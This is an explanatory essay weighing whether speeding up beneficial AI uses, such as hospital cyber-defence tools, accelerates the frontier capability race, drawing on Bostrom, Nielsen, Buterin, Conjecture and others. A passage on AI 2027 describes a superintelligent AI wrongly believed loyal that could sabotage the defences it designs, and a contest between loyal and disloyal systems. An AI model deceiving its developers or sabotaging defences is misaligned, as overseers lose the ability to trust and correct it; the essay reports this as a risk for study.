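# Does speeding up beneficial AI uses feed the race to build more capable AI?

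## What selective acceleration is, and what it would mean for it to backfire

Selective acceleration means deliberately speeding up the development or adoption of chosen beneficial uses of artificial intelligence (AI), without aiming to speed up AI in general. Typical choices are cyber defence, disease surveillance, forecasting and medical research. Many supporters regard advanced AI as a serious danger and want protective tools to be ready before it arrives. Critics often share this fear but suspect that the effort also hastens frontier development, the building of AI models more capable than any that exist.

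A programme for American hospitals shows how the two could connect. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is a US government agency that funds medical technology. Its *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* names ten teams that will share up to $43 million, if they meet their milestones, to build tools that find and fix software flaws in medical devices. According to ARPA-H's announcement of the programme, the planned software will probe a digital model of a hospital for weak points, then obtain or write a patch for each one it finds, test it and install it. Hospitals need such software because about 53% of their equipment contains critical vulnerabilities and they take an average of 491 days to apply a critical security update, as Hodson reported in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices*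 (2026). Security teams lack the staff to install every update, and clinicians put updates off for fear of disrupting care.

Those 491 days are similar to diffusion lag in AI, the delay between AI being able to do something and people using it for that. A model may be able to write a sound patch today, but hospitals could stay exposed for another year because nobody has connected the model to the infusion pumps, checked the patch or persuaded the ward to switch the pumps off for an hour. Much of selective acceleration is shortening this lag for a particular use.

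Now suppose that one of the ten teams rents a language model from a leading AI company to write its patches. The company can spend the fees on compute, the computing power used to build and run AI models. Some of that compute goes to inference, which means running a finished model for its users, and some to training a more capable successor. Competitors who see the successor coming may hurry their own. The result would be a capability race, a competition in frontier development in which companies or states each move faster for fear of falling behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), drawing on earlier work about nanotechnology weapons, described the same incentive in an arms race, where each competitor does best by escalating, whatever the others do. Nobody at ARPA-H intends this, and one team's fees may be far too small to matter. The dispute is over whether they do matter, and whether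 thousands of such purchases together do.

### From differential technological development to chosen applications

In the same paper, Bostrom coined the term differential technological development for the policy of advancing risk-reducing technologies ahead of risk-increasing ones. He thought bans probably could not stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. But he thought people could still influence how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps in what order. For example, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. According to the EA Forum's encyclopaedia-style entry *Differential progress*, he offered the proposal as an alternative to slowing down technology as a whole.

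Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, found Bostrom's paper too dismissive of bans, since a lock on the front door is worth having even though it will not stop a determined burglar. Bostrom also listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies "especially worth promoting", because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would put it on that list. He takes the change of opinion as a sign that well-informed people can disagree completely about which technologies are defensive, and he warns funders, who increasingly spend money under this heading, to keep re-examining their choices.

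In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) recommended that governments consider the proposal when setting research budgets and regulating technology, and that philanthropic funders consider it too. The proposal reached a wider public through Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum. His November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* introduced d/acc, his programme of defensive, decentralised and democratic acceleration. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin (2025) later explained in *d/acc* that he wants technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority.

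The related label def/acc refers to a narrower version of d/acc that keeps the defensive aim but drops the demands about power. A hospital that buys its protection from one of the largest AI companies may therefore serve the goals of def/acc well but those of d/acc poorly. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviewed Buterin, told its listeners about a def/acc programme at the start-up investor EF.

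In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for the research organisation Forethought in March 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt proposed "differential application development", which means speeding up beneficial AI applications rather than shaping the underlying technology. They described it as differential technological development narrowed to accelerating applications that increase safety. They explicitly excluded slowing risky applications, which they considered harder to do and more likely to make enemies.

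So a policy that began with slowing some technologies and speeding up others had, by 2025, a prominent version that included only the speeding up. The criticism of his first essay that Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who told him that if powerful AI is only a few years away, building good things is not enough and someone must also "slow down the bad". He granted that the essay had offered no specific strategy for that.

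### Building a tool, getting it adopted, and paying a frontier developer

People who speak of "accelerating" a beneficial use may mean any of three acts, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Through UPGRADE, ARPA-H mainly pays teams to build new tools. The ten lead organisations include the Georgia Institute of Technology, Vanderbilt University, Siemens Healthineers and the security firm Trail of Bits, and none of the ten is a frontier developer. Money reaches a frontier developer only if a team rents its model, and the team could use a freely downloadable one instead.

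Getting a tool adopted is different work, and it doesn't require users to pay. In October 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the US health department launched Project Lifeline 250 (Geller, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*, 2026). The six-month pilot in South Carolina connects rural hospitals with technology companies that serve them for free (Starks, *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*, 2026). It covers cybersecurity help in general, not only AI, but a government could spread an AI tool the same way, and the hospitals would add nothing directly to anyone's revenue.

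Critics mostly have in mind payments to frontier developers, but a developer may also spend money to get its products adopted. OpenAI pledged more than $1 billion in subsidised AI tools and resources to protect Ukraine's infrastructure, as Johnson reported in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (2026). Ukraine adopts OpenAI's products while OpenAI bears part of the cost. Such a deal may drain OpenAI's funds in the short run, but it may also bring the company later customers, a good reputation and experience of real attacks, so the subsidy alone doesn't show whether the deal feeds the race to build more capable AI.

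Because of this distinction, evidence about one way of speeding up beneficial uses may not apply to another. Proof that customers' fees pay for larger models would count against buying a subscription from a frontier developer, but it would have little bearing on a grant to a university. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* recommends several measures that don't involve buying from a frontier developer, including curating datasets, building better user interfaces and persuading those who control compute to assign more of it to protective uses. That last measure redirects existing compute, though a developer could respond by buying more.

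### The suspected routes of harm

Critics have proposed several ways in which a beneficial use of AI might contribute to frontier AI development or otherwise undo its own benefits. These fall into five groups.

- Money: fees and investment that beneficial uses attract help frontier developers to pay for the compute and staff behind their next models.
- Legitimacy and cover: visible good works make rapid AI progress in general look deserved, and companies or politicians can cite them when they oppose restraint.
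- Spillover: techniques, data, skills or people from one use of AI help another use, which may be an attack, or help frontier development itself.
- State rivalry: a government that adopts AI quickly for its own protection may look to a rival government as if it were pulling ahead, and the rival speeds up in reply.
- Risk compensation: people take more risk because protection has improved, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

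These routes can operate separately. In October 2026, Google said its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had found a critical flaw that exposed sensitive data in hospital software used around the world (Bruce, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*, 2026). The discovery didn't require any hospital to buy anything, but it reflected well on a frontier model. Work under UPGRADE could also spill over. Hawksbill, a firm in Honolulu, is to model how expert hackers think and make decisions, in order to build better detection tools for hospitals. Such a model is dual use, meaning people can use it to protect or to harm, because whatever helps a defender anticipate a skilled attacker could also help an unskilled attacker imitate one.

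Nielsen illustrates risk compensation with Ronald Reagan's proposed Cold War shield against long-range missiles. Although the shield looked purely defensive, many analysts argued that it would make the United States less vulnerable to retaliation and therefore more likely to strike first, and that the Soviet Union might do something rash in anticipation. The United States never built the shield as proposed, so the example gives a reason to look for the effect but can't show how large it is.

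### Weighing the benefit against the time

All this leaves open how much harm it would take for selective acceleration to be a mistake. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt set out the comparison in words. On one side they put the expected benefit of having the application earlier. On the other they put the expected amount by which the world would be better prepared if AI as a whole arrived later, as it would if nobody pursued the application. In symbols, the net value is

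B − vt

where B is the benefit of having the application earlier, t is the time by which frontier development comes forward as a result, and v is the cost per unit of that time. The time t might be hours or weeks. The cost v stands for whatever people would have done with the extra time, such as research on making AI safe, legislation or the repair of vulnerable software.

In an example with invented numbers, a hospital tool has a benefit B of 100 points, and each day by which it brings frontier development forward subtracts 40 points. If the tool brings development forward by one day, its net value is 60 points. At two and a half days the net value is zero. At four days it is minus 60, and the world is worse off than if nobody had built the tool.

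People use the word "backfire" for each of these outcomes, but the outcomes call for very different evidence and advice. If only some of the benefit is lost, the funder should go ahead, perhaps with a cheaper supplier or a less revealing method. If all of it is lost, the money would do more good elsewhere. Only the last outcome, where t exceeds B divided by v, supports the claim that the funder did harm. A critic who shows that a beneficial use brought frontier development forward has shown only that t is above zero, which is a much weaker finding than t being above B divided by v.

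B and t are both counterfactual effects, meaning the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a security company would have sold hospitals the same tool six months later, then B is only the value of six months' protection. B may be smaller still because of swamping, in which market forces or general AI progress overtake a deliberate push and leave it with little lasting effect. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that long-lasting boosts will be hard to achieve, but point out that a brief one can be valuable if it comes at a crucial moment.

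The harm must also be compared with what would have happened without the funding. If other customers would have bought the developer's services anyway, or investors would have supplied the same sum, the funder's fees change little and t is close to zero. The worst use of the funder's money is to pay a frontier developer for a tool it was about to build with its own money, because the public gains almost nothing and the developer can spend the cash on something else.

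The value of t need not be positive, either. For applications far from core AI research, such as automated negotiation tools, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt see two small opposing effects. Publicity may attract investment in AI and shorten the wait for more powerful systems, while the work may draw talented people away from other parts of AI and lengthen it. They expect the net effect to be very small. Applications that automate research could have a larger effect, because methods for automating one field may carry over to another.

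Money, political cover and state rivalry do harm mainly through t, by bringing frontier development forward. Skills that spill over to attackers instead reduce B, because they help attackers break into hospital systems as well as helping hospitals defend them. Risk compensation can reduce B or increase t. B shrinks if hospital managers keep obsolete machines connected because the new software monitors them, and t grows if a developer releases a risky model sooner because hospitals now seem safe.

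The formula also simplifies by treating every lost day as equally harmful. A day lost just before a dangerous system arrives may do far more harm than one lost years earlier. Buterin thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work, which would make v small most of the time and very large near the end.

The deepest disagreement is over v. The AI safety company Conjecture took it to be plainly positive. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) says that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned artificial general intelligence (AI of broadly human ability whose goals conflict with ours) above 10% should find speeding up public progress towards it "obviously bad". Conjecture allowed that circumstances might require doing so, but asked for much stronger evidence than people usually demand.

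Other people think v is zero or negative. It is zero if society would waste the extra time, and negative if delay does more harm than good, for example because patients die waiting for medicines that better AI would have found. Bostrom's 2002 paper includes a similar argument, that people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, and an early arrival would shorten their exposure to other dangers. *In favor of accelerating problems you’re trying to solve*, a reply to Conjecture, cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the first atomic bombs and later advocated mutual deterrence, which the reply credits with averting nuclear war. That reading of the Cold War is disputable, and one case in which the world survived cannot show that hurrying was wise.

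If someone sets v at zero, a beneficial use can disappoint only if its B is small or negative. Someone who sets v below zero counts each day that frontier development is brought forward as a further gain, and so has little reason to be selective about which uses to accelerate.

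## The case that faster beneficial deployment feeds the race

Critics who expect selective acceleration to backfire think every day before very capable AI arrives is very valuable, and they doubt that defensive tools can make up for the days lost. Their argument has four premises.

1. Very capable AI may arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so the remaining time is scarce and valuable.
2. Most beneficial uses of AI run on models from frontier developers.
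3. When those uses succeed, they strengthen the companies whose speed is the problem, and very capable AI arrives sooner.
4. Defensive tools cannot make up for the lost time, because they would have to hold in every domain where AI could cause a catastrophe.
5. Speeding up beneficial uses therefore leaves the world worse off.

The premises come from different critics, and not all of them accept the conclusion. Nielsen, for example, thinks much safety work has strengthened the AI companies, yet he supports d/acc. In the comparison B − vt, scarce time makes v large, stronger developers make t positive, and incomplete defences make B small.

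### The two excuses Conjecture rejects

Conjecture published its warning in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It was warning people who work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, about research that makes models more capable. But a supporter of selective acceleration might well offer either of the excuses Conjecture rejects.

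Conjecture criticised the excuse that others would soon do the same work anyway, using Paul Christiano as its example. Christiano developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that human judges prefer. He had argued that simpler methods worked nearly as well and that somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. Conjecture replied that before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little market pressure, so an idea that seems obvious to one person might have gone unused. It added that if every alignment researcher made the same excuse, their small contributions would quickly add up.

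Conjecture also claimed that small early gains have large later effects, and drew a graph of exponential progress in which a slight push brings the first lethal AI much closer. In the comments on the post, a researcher who had worked on alignment at Google DeepMind objected that the "slight" push in the graph equalled everything the rest of the field would achieve in at least a third of the time remaining. Exponential growth also doesn't increase the time saved by an early gain. If AI capability doubles every year, a discovery that raises it by 1% brings each later milestone forward by about five days, which is how long the field would have needed to make the same gain.

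The claim holds only if a discovery raises the rate of growth itself. One of the post's writers gave such an example in a reply, a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment, which compounds at 20% a year. If a milestone is five years away and the discovery makes the whole field progress 1% faster throughout, the milestone arrives about 18 days early instead of five days early. So the graph proves nothing, but a beneficial use that keeps attracting new money could bring the milestone forward by more than its own technical contribution suggests.

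The other excuse concerns capability overhangs, which are abilities of existing models that people have not yet discovered or put to use. Christiano feared that holding back RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and that change would come later but more abruptly. Conjecture answered that closing an overhang itself advances capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step. For a few years only a small circle of hobbyists knew the technique. Once it became public, developers began training models to reason that way, and the models improved significantly.

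A related excuse is that developers should use the world's computer chips as they become available, so that no stockpile is waiting when a breakthrough comes. The companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects this in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*. An AI that needs much of the world's hardware might soon discover how to run a thousand copies of itself on the same chips, so a sudden jump in capability would come anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the excuse in 2023 and then sought to build far more hardware, which creates the stockpile he had warned about.

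Diffusion lag is a kind of overhang, so Conjecture's objection also applies to selective acceleration, though unevenly. A commenter on the post suggested that closing an overhang is clearly good only if someone will almost certainly close it eventually, and if closing it early attracts no extra money and yields no new insight into building AI. When a hospital adopts a patching tool, it uses an ability the tool's developer already knows about. The developer therefore learns much less than developers did from the spread of chain-of-thought prompting, but the adoption may still bring in money.

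Conjecture wanted an "overwhelming" case for any such exception, for two reasons. Investors, journals and the public reward new capabilities, so people will find plausible arguments for them whether or not the arguments are sound. A single group can also go ahead without anyone else's agreement, so the most optimistic group decides for everybody. The DeepMind researcher replied that alignment researchers feel the opposite pressures, because their colleagues admire safety work and many of them dread contributing to a catastrophe. Demanding strong evidence makes sense when someone sets out to make AI more capable, but it's harder to justify for a vaccine programme that rents a model, because the harm from the rental is what is in dispute.

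### Faster AI as a by-product of safety work

RLHF is also the critics' best historical example of well-intentioned work speeding up the race. Nielsen (*ASI existential risk*, 2025) recounts that earlier chatbots often gave offensive replies, and that RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the media to welcome it. ChatGPT became one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history and helped set off a heavily funded race towards superintelligence. Nielsen concludes that alignment work makes the commercial development of superintelligence "far more tractable".

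In the later *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) calls much alignment research "market-supplied safety", meaning safety that companies pay for because their customers want it. Microsoft had learned the need for it in 2016, when users taught its chatbot Tay to repeat racial slurs. But if customers wanted polite chatbots so much, companies had good reason to find a way to make them without help from people worried about extinction. The stronger the incentives Nielsen describes, the less those people sped up AI development by helping.

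In the essay *AI acceleration from a safety perspective*, Hobbhahn and Räuker treat faster AI progress as a by-product of alignment research, as when a safety team finds a more efficient way to train models. From a rough keyword count of papers from 2021, they estimated that about one AI paper in a hundred concerned safety, which suggests a small effect. But safety researchers may be unusually interested in the most advanced systems, and their methods can leak. A published result can also speed up competitors just by showing that something is possible. EleutherAI, a group that builds openly available language models, claimed that more than 99% of the damage from the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 was done the moment the paper appeared.

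Hobbhahn and Räuker compared three policies for researchers who don't think alignment is solved. Researchers can avoid accelerating AI at all. They can accept some acceleration as a side effect, in the hope that safe models will perform well enough for everyone to adopt them. Or they can try to control the most advanced technology and decide who gets access to it. Avoidance looks better if alignment is very hard or little time is left, and control looks better if the other developers are reckless. Hobbhahn and Räuker found no policy clearly best, and thought avoidance would be the natural choice if everybody in AI worked on alignment. In their view, acceleration may therefore have benefits, such as a safer model in wide use, while the third premise includes only its harms.

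Anthropic is the best-known attempt at that bargain. Former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021 and said they would put safety first. In March 2023 Anthropic reported that it had trained the first version of Claude a year earlier and kept it for safety research, releasing it commercially only after the gap with publicly available models had narrowed. Yet by October 2024 it was offering a model that could operate a user's computer, ahead of its main competitors. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, though he hopes he is wrong. A careful company in the lead may also speed up its competitors, since knowledge leaks. An article in Lawfare argues that when the leader in AI speeds up, competitors often catch up faster. A safety-minded developer can therefore end up competing on capability,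 but this evidence doesn't show how much later today's models would have arrived without Anthropic.

Nielsen proposes that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful, or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. He doesn't conclude that they should stop building protective technology, but he thinks work outside the companies is nearly always the better contribution. By this standard, ARPA-H's grants to universities and security firms do well, particularly if the teams use freely downloadable models. OpenAI's subsidised protection for Ukraine does worse, however much good it does there, because it makes a country's infrastructure depend on a frontier developer. Funders therefore have some control over whether the second premise holds.

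### Why critics doubt that defences can repay the time

Faster progress might still be justified if the defences were good enough. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt they will be. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to build the means to halt frontier AI development. They discuss defensive acceleration as one hope for a world much like today's, where governments regulate lightly and advanced AI eventually reaches many people, including terrorists.

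In such a world, they argue, defensive technology would have to work "in all relevant domains", by which they mean blocking every weapon of mass destruction. They call this a very strong requirement. Biological weapons in particular look much easier to make than to stop, and threats of retaliation can't make up for missing defences because they don't deter a suicide terrorist. They also expect misaligned AI to remain dangerous even if defences against human attackers succeeded.

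Barnett and Scher object to relying on defensive acceleration, but they accept that it may avert some risks. They mention that monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some biological dangers at small cost. Strong controls on the supply chains for dangerous technology would, in their view, make defensive acceleration more likely to succeed, though these would need much more government involvement. They also list a world protected by defensive technology among the plausible ways the present course could end well.

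Other writers support the gloomy view of biology. According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, an August 2025 report from the research organisation RAND found that biology today favours the attacker. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that faster science brings humanity closer to the knowledge needed to make a pathogen that could kill everyone. Nielsen adds that people often respond to new threats with society-wide measures, which institutions are slow to put in place. He compares this to fire safety. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on it, including materials, building codes and detection. He points out that people control fire mainly through measures like these, rather than by putting guardrails on matches. If AI speeds up the discovery of threats but not the adoption of society-wide defences, attackers gain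 an advantage.

Strengthening defence in one domain can also weaken it in another. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* imagines a country that walls itself off against a hostile neighbour, making the neighbour's attack six times as costly relative to the defence. But a second neighbour has a stock of highly contagious biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border, and the walls remove that fear. The example shows only that such a reversal is possible. The essay criticises "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety comes mainly from inventing more defensive technology, but supports "careful defensive steering" as part of a wider effort.

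It is also unclear who would build the defences. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a leading company builds superintelligent AI and wrongly believes that it is loyal. Buterin replied that defensive technology could make it much harder for such an AI to destroy humanity. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, objected that by then only disloyal AI systems might be able to design those defences, and that they could sabotage the designs. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI could be expected to stay ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

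### How long the defences must hold

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. The other three show at most that time is valuable and that beneficial uses leave us with less of it. To show that the world ends up worse off, a critic must also show that the lost time is worth more than the protection. Nobody has measured the lost time well, so the quickest way to reach that conclusion is to argue that the protection is worth almost nothing. The requirement that defences hold everywhere seems to support this, because patching a hospital's software helps little in a pandemic that nobody can stop.

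That requirement is much harder to meet forever than for a few years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five kinds of attack could each cause a catastrophe, and that each of the five defences has a 95% chance of holding in any given year. The chance that all of them hold for three years is 0.95^15, or about 46%. If better tools raise each defence's yearly chance to 98%, the three-year chance rises to about 74%. Over thirty years, the same tools raise the chance that all five hold from 0.05% to only about 5%.

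| Period | Each defence holds with 95% chance a year | Each defence holds with 98% chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 46% | 74% |
| 30 years | 0.05% | 5% |

The defences are inadequate over thirty years, but over three years the same tools would be among the most valuable things anyone could build, although they guarantee nothing in any domain. Getting them would justify speeding up frontier development by a few days, unless those days were extraordinarily valuable.

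The calculation generously assumes that the five defences fail independently and that attackers get no better from year to year. A disloyal superintelligence might undermine all five at once. Unless something more lasting replaces the defences during the three years, they only postpone the catastrophe. Barnett and Scher propose an international halt to frontier development, but governments would first have to build the technical and legal means to enforce it. Defences that hold in the meantime would help Barnett and Scher's own plan.

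Kokotajlo agrees that people will have more time to develop and install defences if very capable AI takes longer to arrive. But he fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind a disloyal one would lose a contest between them. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lag seems fine, because taking over and building physical infrastructure would each take years. They disagree largely about how fast an attack could unfold, which no one can yet test.

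A short period also favours defences that can be ready quickly. New building standards or a redesigned public health system might not be ready within three years, but a tool that cut most of the 491-day wait hospitals face for a critical patch could protect them for much of that time.

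## The case that defensive deployment is nearly always worth it

Defensive deployment means using AI to protect people against attack, accident or disaster. Supporters think it is nearly always worth it because, in the comparison B − vt, there is little or nothing to subtract from the benefit B. Some believe its effect on the capability race is too small to matter, so t is close to zero. Others believe that a faster frontier does no harm on balance, or even does good, so v is zero or negative.

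Proof that hospital contracts speed up frontier development would trouble the supporters who think the effect is small and leave the others untroubled or even pleased.

### Getting the protective tool there first

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make the fullest case that the effect is small. Their main article for Forethought gives nine examples of applications worth speeding up. Some, such as forecasting tools, would help people see what is coming, and others, such as software that negotiates or checks whether countries are keeping to a treaty, would help them reach agreements. The rest deal with particular dangers by automating AI safety research, strengthening information security or watching for pandemic pathogens.

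They expect markets to supply most valuable applications soon after the technology makes them possible, and find it hard to imagine bringing one forward by decades. But there are still more good opportunities in AI than people and money to pursue them. A funder might speed up a product that companies already want to sell by only a few weeks or months, but might speed up one that few customers would pay for by many months or even years.

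Getting a defensive tool a few months sooner can matter a great deal if it then arrives before the danger instead of after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI able to break into hospitals on a large scale will exist in 12 months, and that hospitals will have a good automatic patching tool in 14, leaving them exposed for two months. A grant then brings the tool forward by three months, to month 11. The grant also speeds up frontier development, so the dangerous AI arrives a week early, but hospitals still have their tool about three weeks before it.

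However, the grant speeds up only one defence, while bringing frontier development forward by a week hastens every danger that depends on more capable AI, including those nobody is preparing for. If the grant brought frontier development forward by two months instead, the dangerous AI would arrive in month 10, before the tool. Hospitals would be exposed for one month, rather than the two they would face without the grant, but everyone would have two months less to prepare for the other dangers.

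### Why the effect on the pace might be small

So Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt need a reason to expect an effect closer to a week than to two months. They argue that some applications, such as automated negotiation, are far from core AI research and could change its pace only slightly, through hype and diverted talent. They conclude that if someone has picked such an application for its large benefits, those benefits will very likely matter more than its effect on that pace.

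This general argument doesn't cover applications closer to AI research, so the funder has to weigh their benefit against the lost time. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think some applications will probably be valuable enough to justify faster AI, however much a person dislikes it. They also expect people who abstain to give up more over time, because AI tools will do a growing share of the important work.

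Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt name hype and diverted talent, but defensive deployment could feed the race in other ways too. If a negotiation tool runs on a rented model, the model's developer earns money every time somebody uses it, even if the tool attracts no publicity. A rival government might also speed up its own AI work after seeing the tool in use. These additional effects may be tiny, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't estimate their size, or that of the two they name. Cyber defence is also closer to AI research than negotiation is, because a system that repairs hospital software has to write code, which is also part of building AI.

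They give two reasons for speeding up good applications instead of slowing down bad ones. First, it's more cooperative. Many people are sincerely trying to advance powerful technologies, and delay does harm, so anyone who tries to slow these technologies down makes opponents, while almost everybody can support better disease surveillance. Second, it's easier. Slowing a technology down may require everyone's agreement, because a single developer can make the breakthrough for all, and if one investor withdraws, another may step in. Someone who wants to build a useful tool doesn't need that agreement.

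Conjecture drew the opposite lesson from the same fact, arguing for caution because the most optimistic group decides for everybody if anyone can go ahead alone. And if others would have stepped in anyway, the funder's money does little to speed up the race but also little to bring protection forward, which is part of the swamping that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt themselves acknowledge.

Advocates would say that funders should choose applications the market neglects. This is also good advice because a tool with few paying customers sends little money to frontier developers. The case for defensive deployment is therefore strongest for tools like free pathogen screening, and weakest for products that leading AI companies are already eager to sell.

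### Buterin's case for defence

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin starts with the value of technology in general. He points out that a century of better food, sanitation and medicine raised life expectancy far more than the two world wars lowered it, and he thinks even a decade's delay would do immense harm. But he doesn't trust the profit motive to choose the right technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them.

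Buterin wants people to choose technologies that make defence easier than attack. These save lives directly, and he thinks they also protect freedom, a benefit people appreciate less. A country with secure computers has less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers. If it can make vaccines quickly, it has less reason to go after people who spread a disease. Switzerland has kept an unusually decentralised government through dangerous times, and Buterin gives much of the credit to its mountains, which make it easier to defend.

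He divides defence into four kinds:

- Resilient physical infrastructure, such as internet links that keep working in a war and the means to live without long supply chains. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains and not from the blasts.
- Protection against disease, including air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, early detection and vaccines that people could make locally and take through the nose within a month of an outbreak.
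- Cyber defence, where reasonable people can agree who the attacker is.
- "Info-defense", where they often can't, as with misinformation. His examples include prediction markets and Community Notes, a system on the social network X that shows corrections which users of differing politics both find helpful.

Much of this list isn't AI. Buying an air filter, for example, gives no money to a frontier developer, and the filter's value doesn't depend on who wins the race. The objection that defensive work backfires therefore applies much less to Buterin's programme as a whole than to the part that uses rented models.

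*Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) admires Buterin's essay but raises several difficulties. Deciding what counts as defensive is hard, since many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. Markets also undersupply safety, because its benefits go to people who don't pay for it, and Buterin didn't explain how to change that. The makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

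His main concern was what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make if people knew how. If any exist, he thinks ignorance is probably the only sensible protection, and Buterin's programme includes no way to preserve that ignorance. Nobody knows whether such recipes exist, but if they do, faster discovery is dangerous no matter how good defences such as air filters are.

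Buterin didn't think speeding up frontier AI was harmless either. He called AI fundamentally different from earlier technologies and discussed superintelligence separately. In his online polls, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in highly advanced AI to a monopoly on it by any of the groups he named. He asked whether a ban on research into extremely advanced AI, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, might be more popular than licensing schemes. Nielsen noted that people who follow a founder of Ethereum are unusually likely to distrust central control, so the polls are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

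### Learning from small shocks

*In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*, the reply to Conjecture, defends what it calls differential acceleration. It argues that holding back is not the safe default, since Prohibition in the United States strengthened organised crime and putting out every forest fire raises the risk of enormous ones. On this view, the value of a given piece of acceleration depends on how far it prompts society to adapt in ways that make AI safer.

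The writer's model for defensive deployment is white-hat hackers, who break into computer systems with the owners' permission so that the owners can fix the weaknesses. The writer proposed adding language models and voice cloning to these hackers' standard toolkits. The hackers could then show an organisation how an AI-assisted fraudster would deceive its staff, so that it could strengthen its defences before a real fraudster tried.

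A supervised hacking test of a hospital works because the hackers have permission, the damage is limited, and the people who learn of the weakness can fix it. The writer's other main example, the freely available image generator Stable Diffusion, fits less well. It supposedly made artists and the public take AI more seriously at almost no risk, but the people whose faces appeared in fake images had not given permission, and the writer does not measure how much anyone adapted.

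A commenter identified a deeper problem with letting society learn from small disasters. People don't know at what level of capability they would lose control of AI, and nobody has shown that they could all stop just short of it. The policy would be excellent if they knew the level and could stop in time.

### When a faster frontier is not a cost

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize (not the Barnett who wrote with Scher), favours faster AI in general. He expects it to bring billions of living people better medicine, greater prosperity and a wider range of products. He gives little weight to effects in the distant future, because experts can't reliably predict the effects of a housing policy over thirty years, let alone those of an AI policy over billions of years.

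The usual objection draws on Bostrom's argument that human extinction would rule out a future of perhaps 10^23 lives, so even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth more than saving billions of people now. Barnett replies that this argument applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid might leave no intelligent life behind, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive and might spread through space. He would still regard human extinction caused by AI as a disaster, but one for the eight billion people alive, and he would weigh it against the lives that faster medicine could save.

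He estimates that during a ten-year delay, nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die of disease and old age, or roughly 100 million a year. By comparison, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

| Delay | Reduction in extinction risk | Expected lives saved by the lower risk | Lives lost through the delay | Barnett's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
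| 1 year | 10 percentage points | 800 million | About 100 million | Worthwhile |
| 10 years | 1 percentage point | 80 million | Nearly 1 billion | Not worthwhile |

On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1.25 percentage points. Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it, so for him v is negative. Someone who expects a year of safety research to lower the risk by two points can accept his arithmetic and still conclude that the delay is worthwhile.

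The threshold also depends on the generous assumption that AI will eventually prevent nearly all deaths from disease and old age. If AI prevented only half of them, a reduction of about 0.6 points would be enough to justify the year. The threshold falls further for anyone who gives some weight to future human generations, or who doubts that an AI civilisation would be an acceptable replacement for them.

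Barnett also believes that technologies become safer through use. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia improved because people saw what went wrong and corrected it in the next version. This is a strong argument for trying an AI tool in a few hospitals before installing it in all of them, but it is weak when the risk is extinction, because nobody would be left to make the correction.

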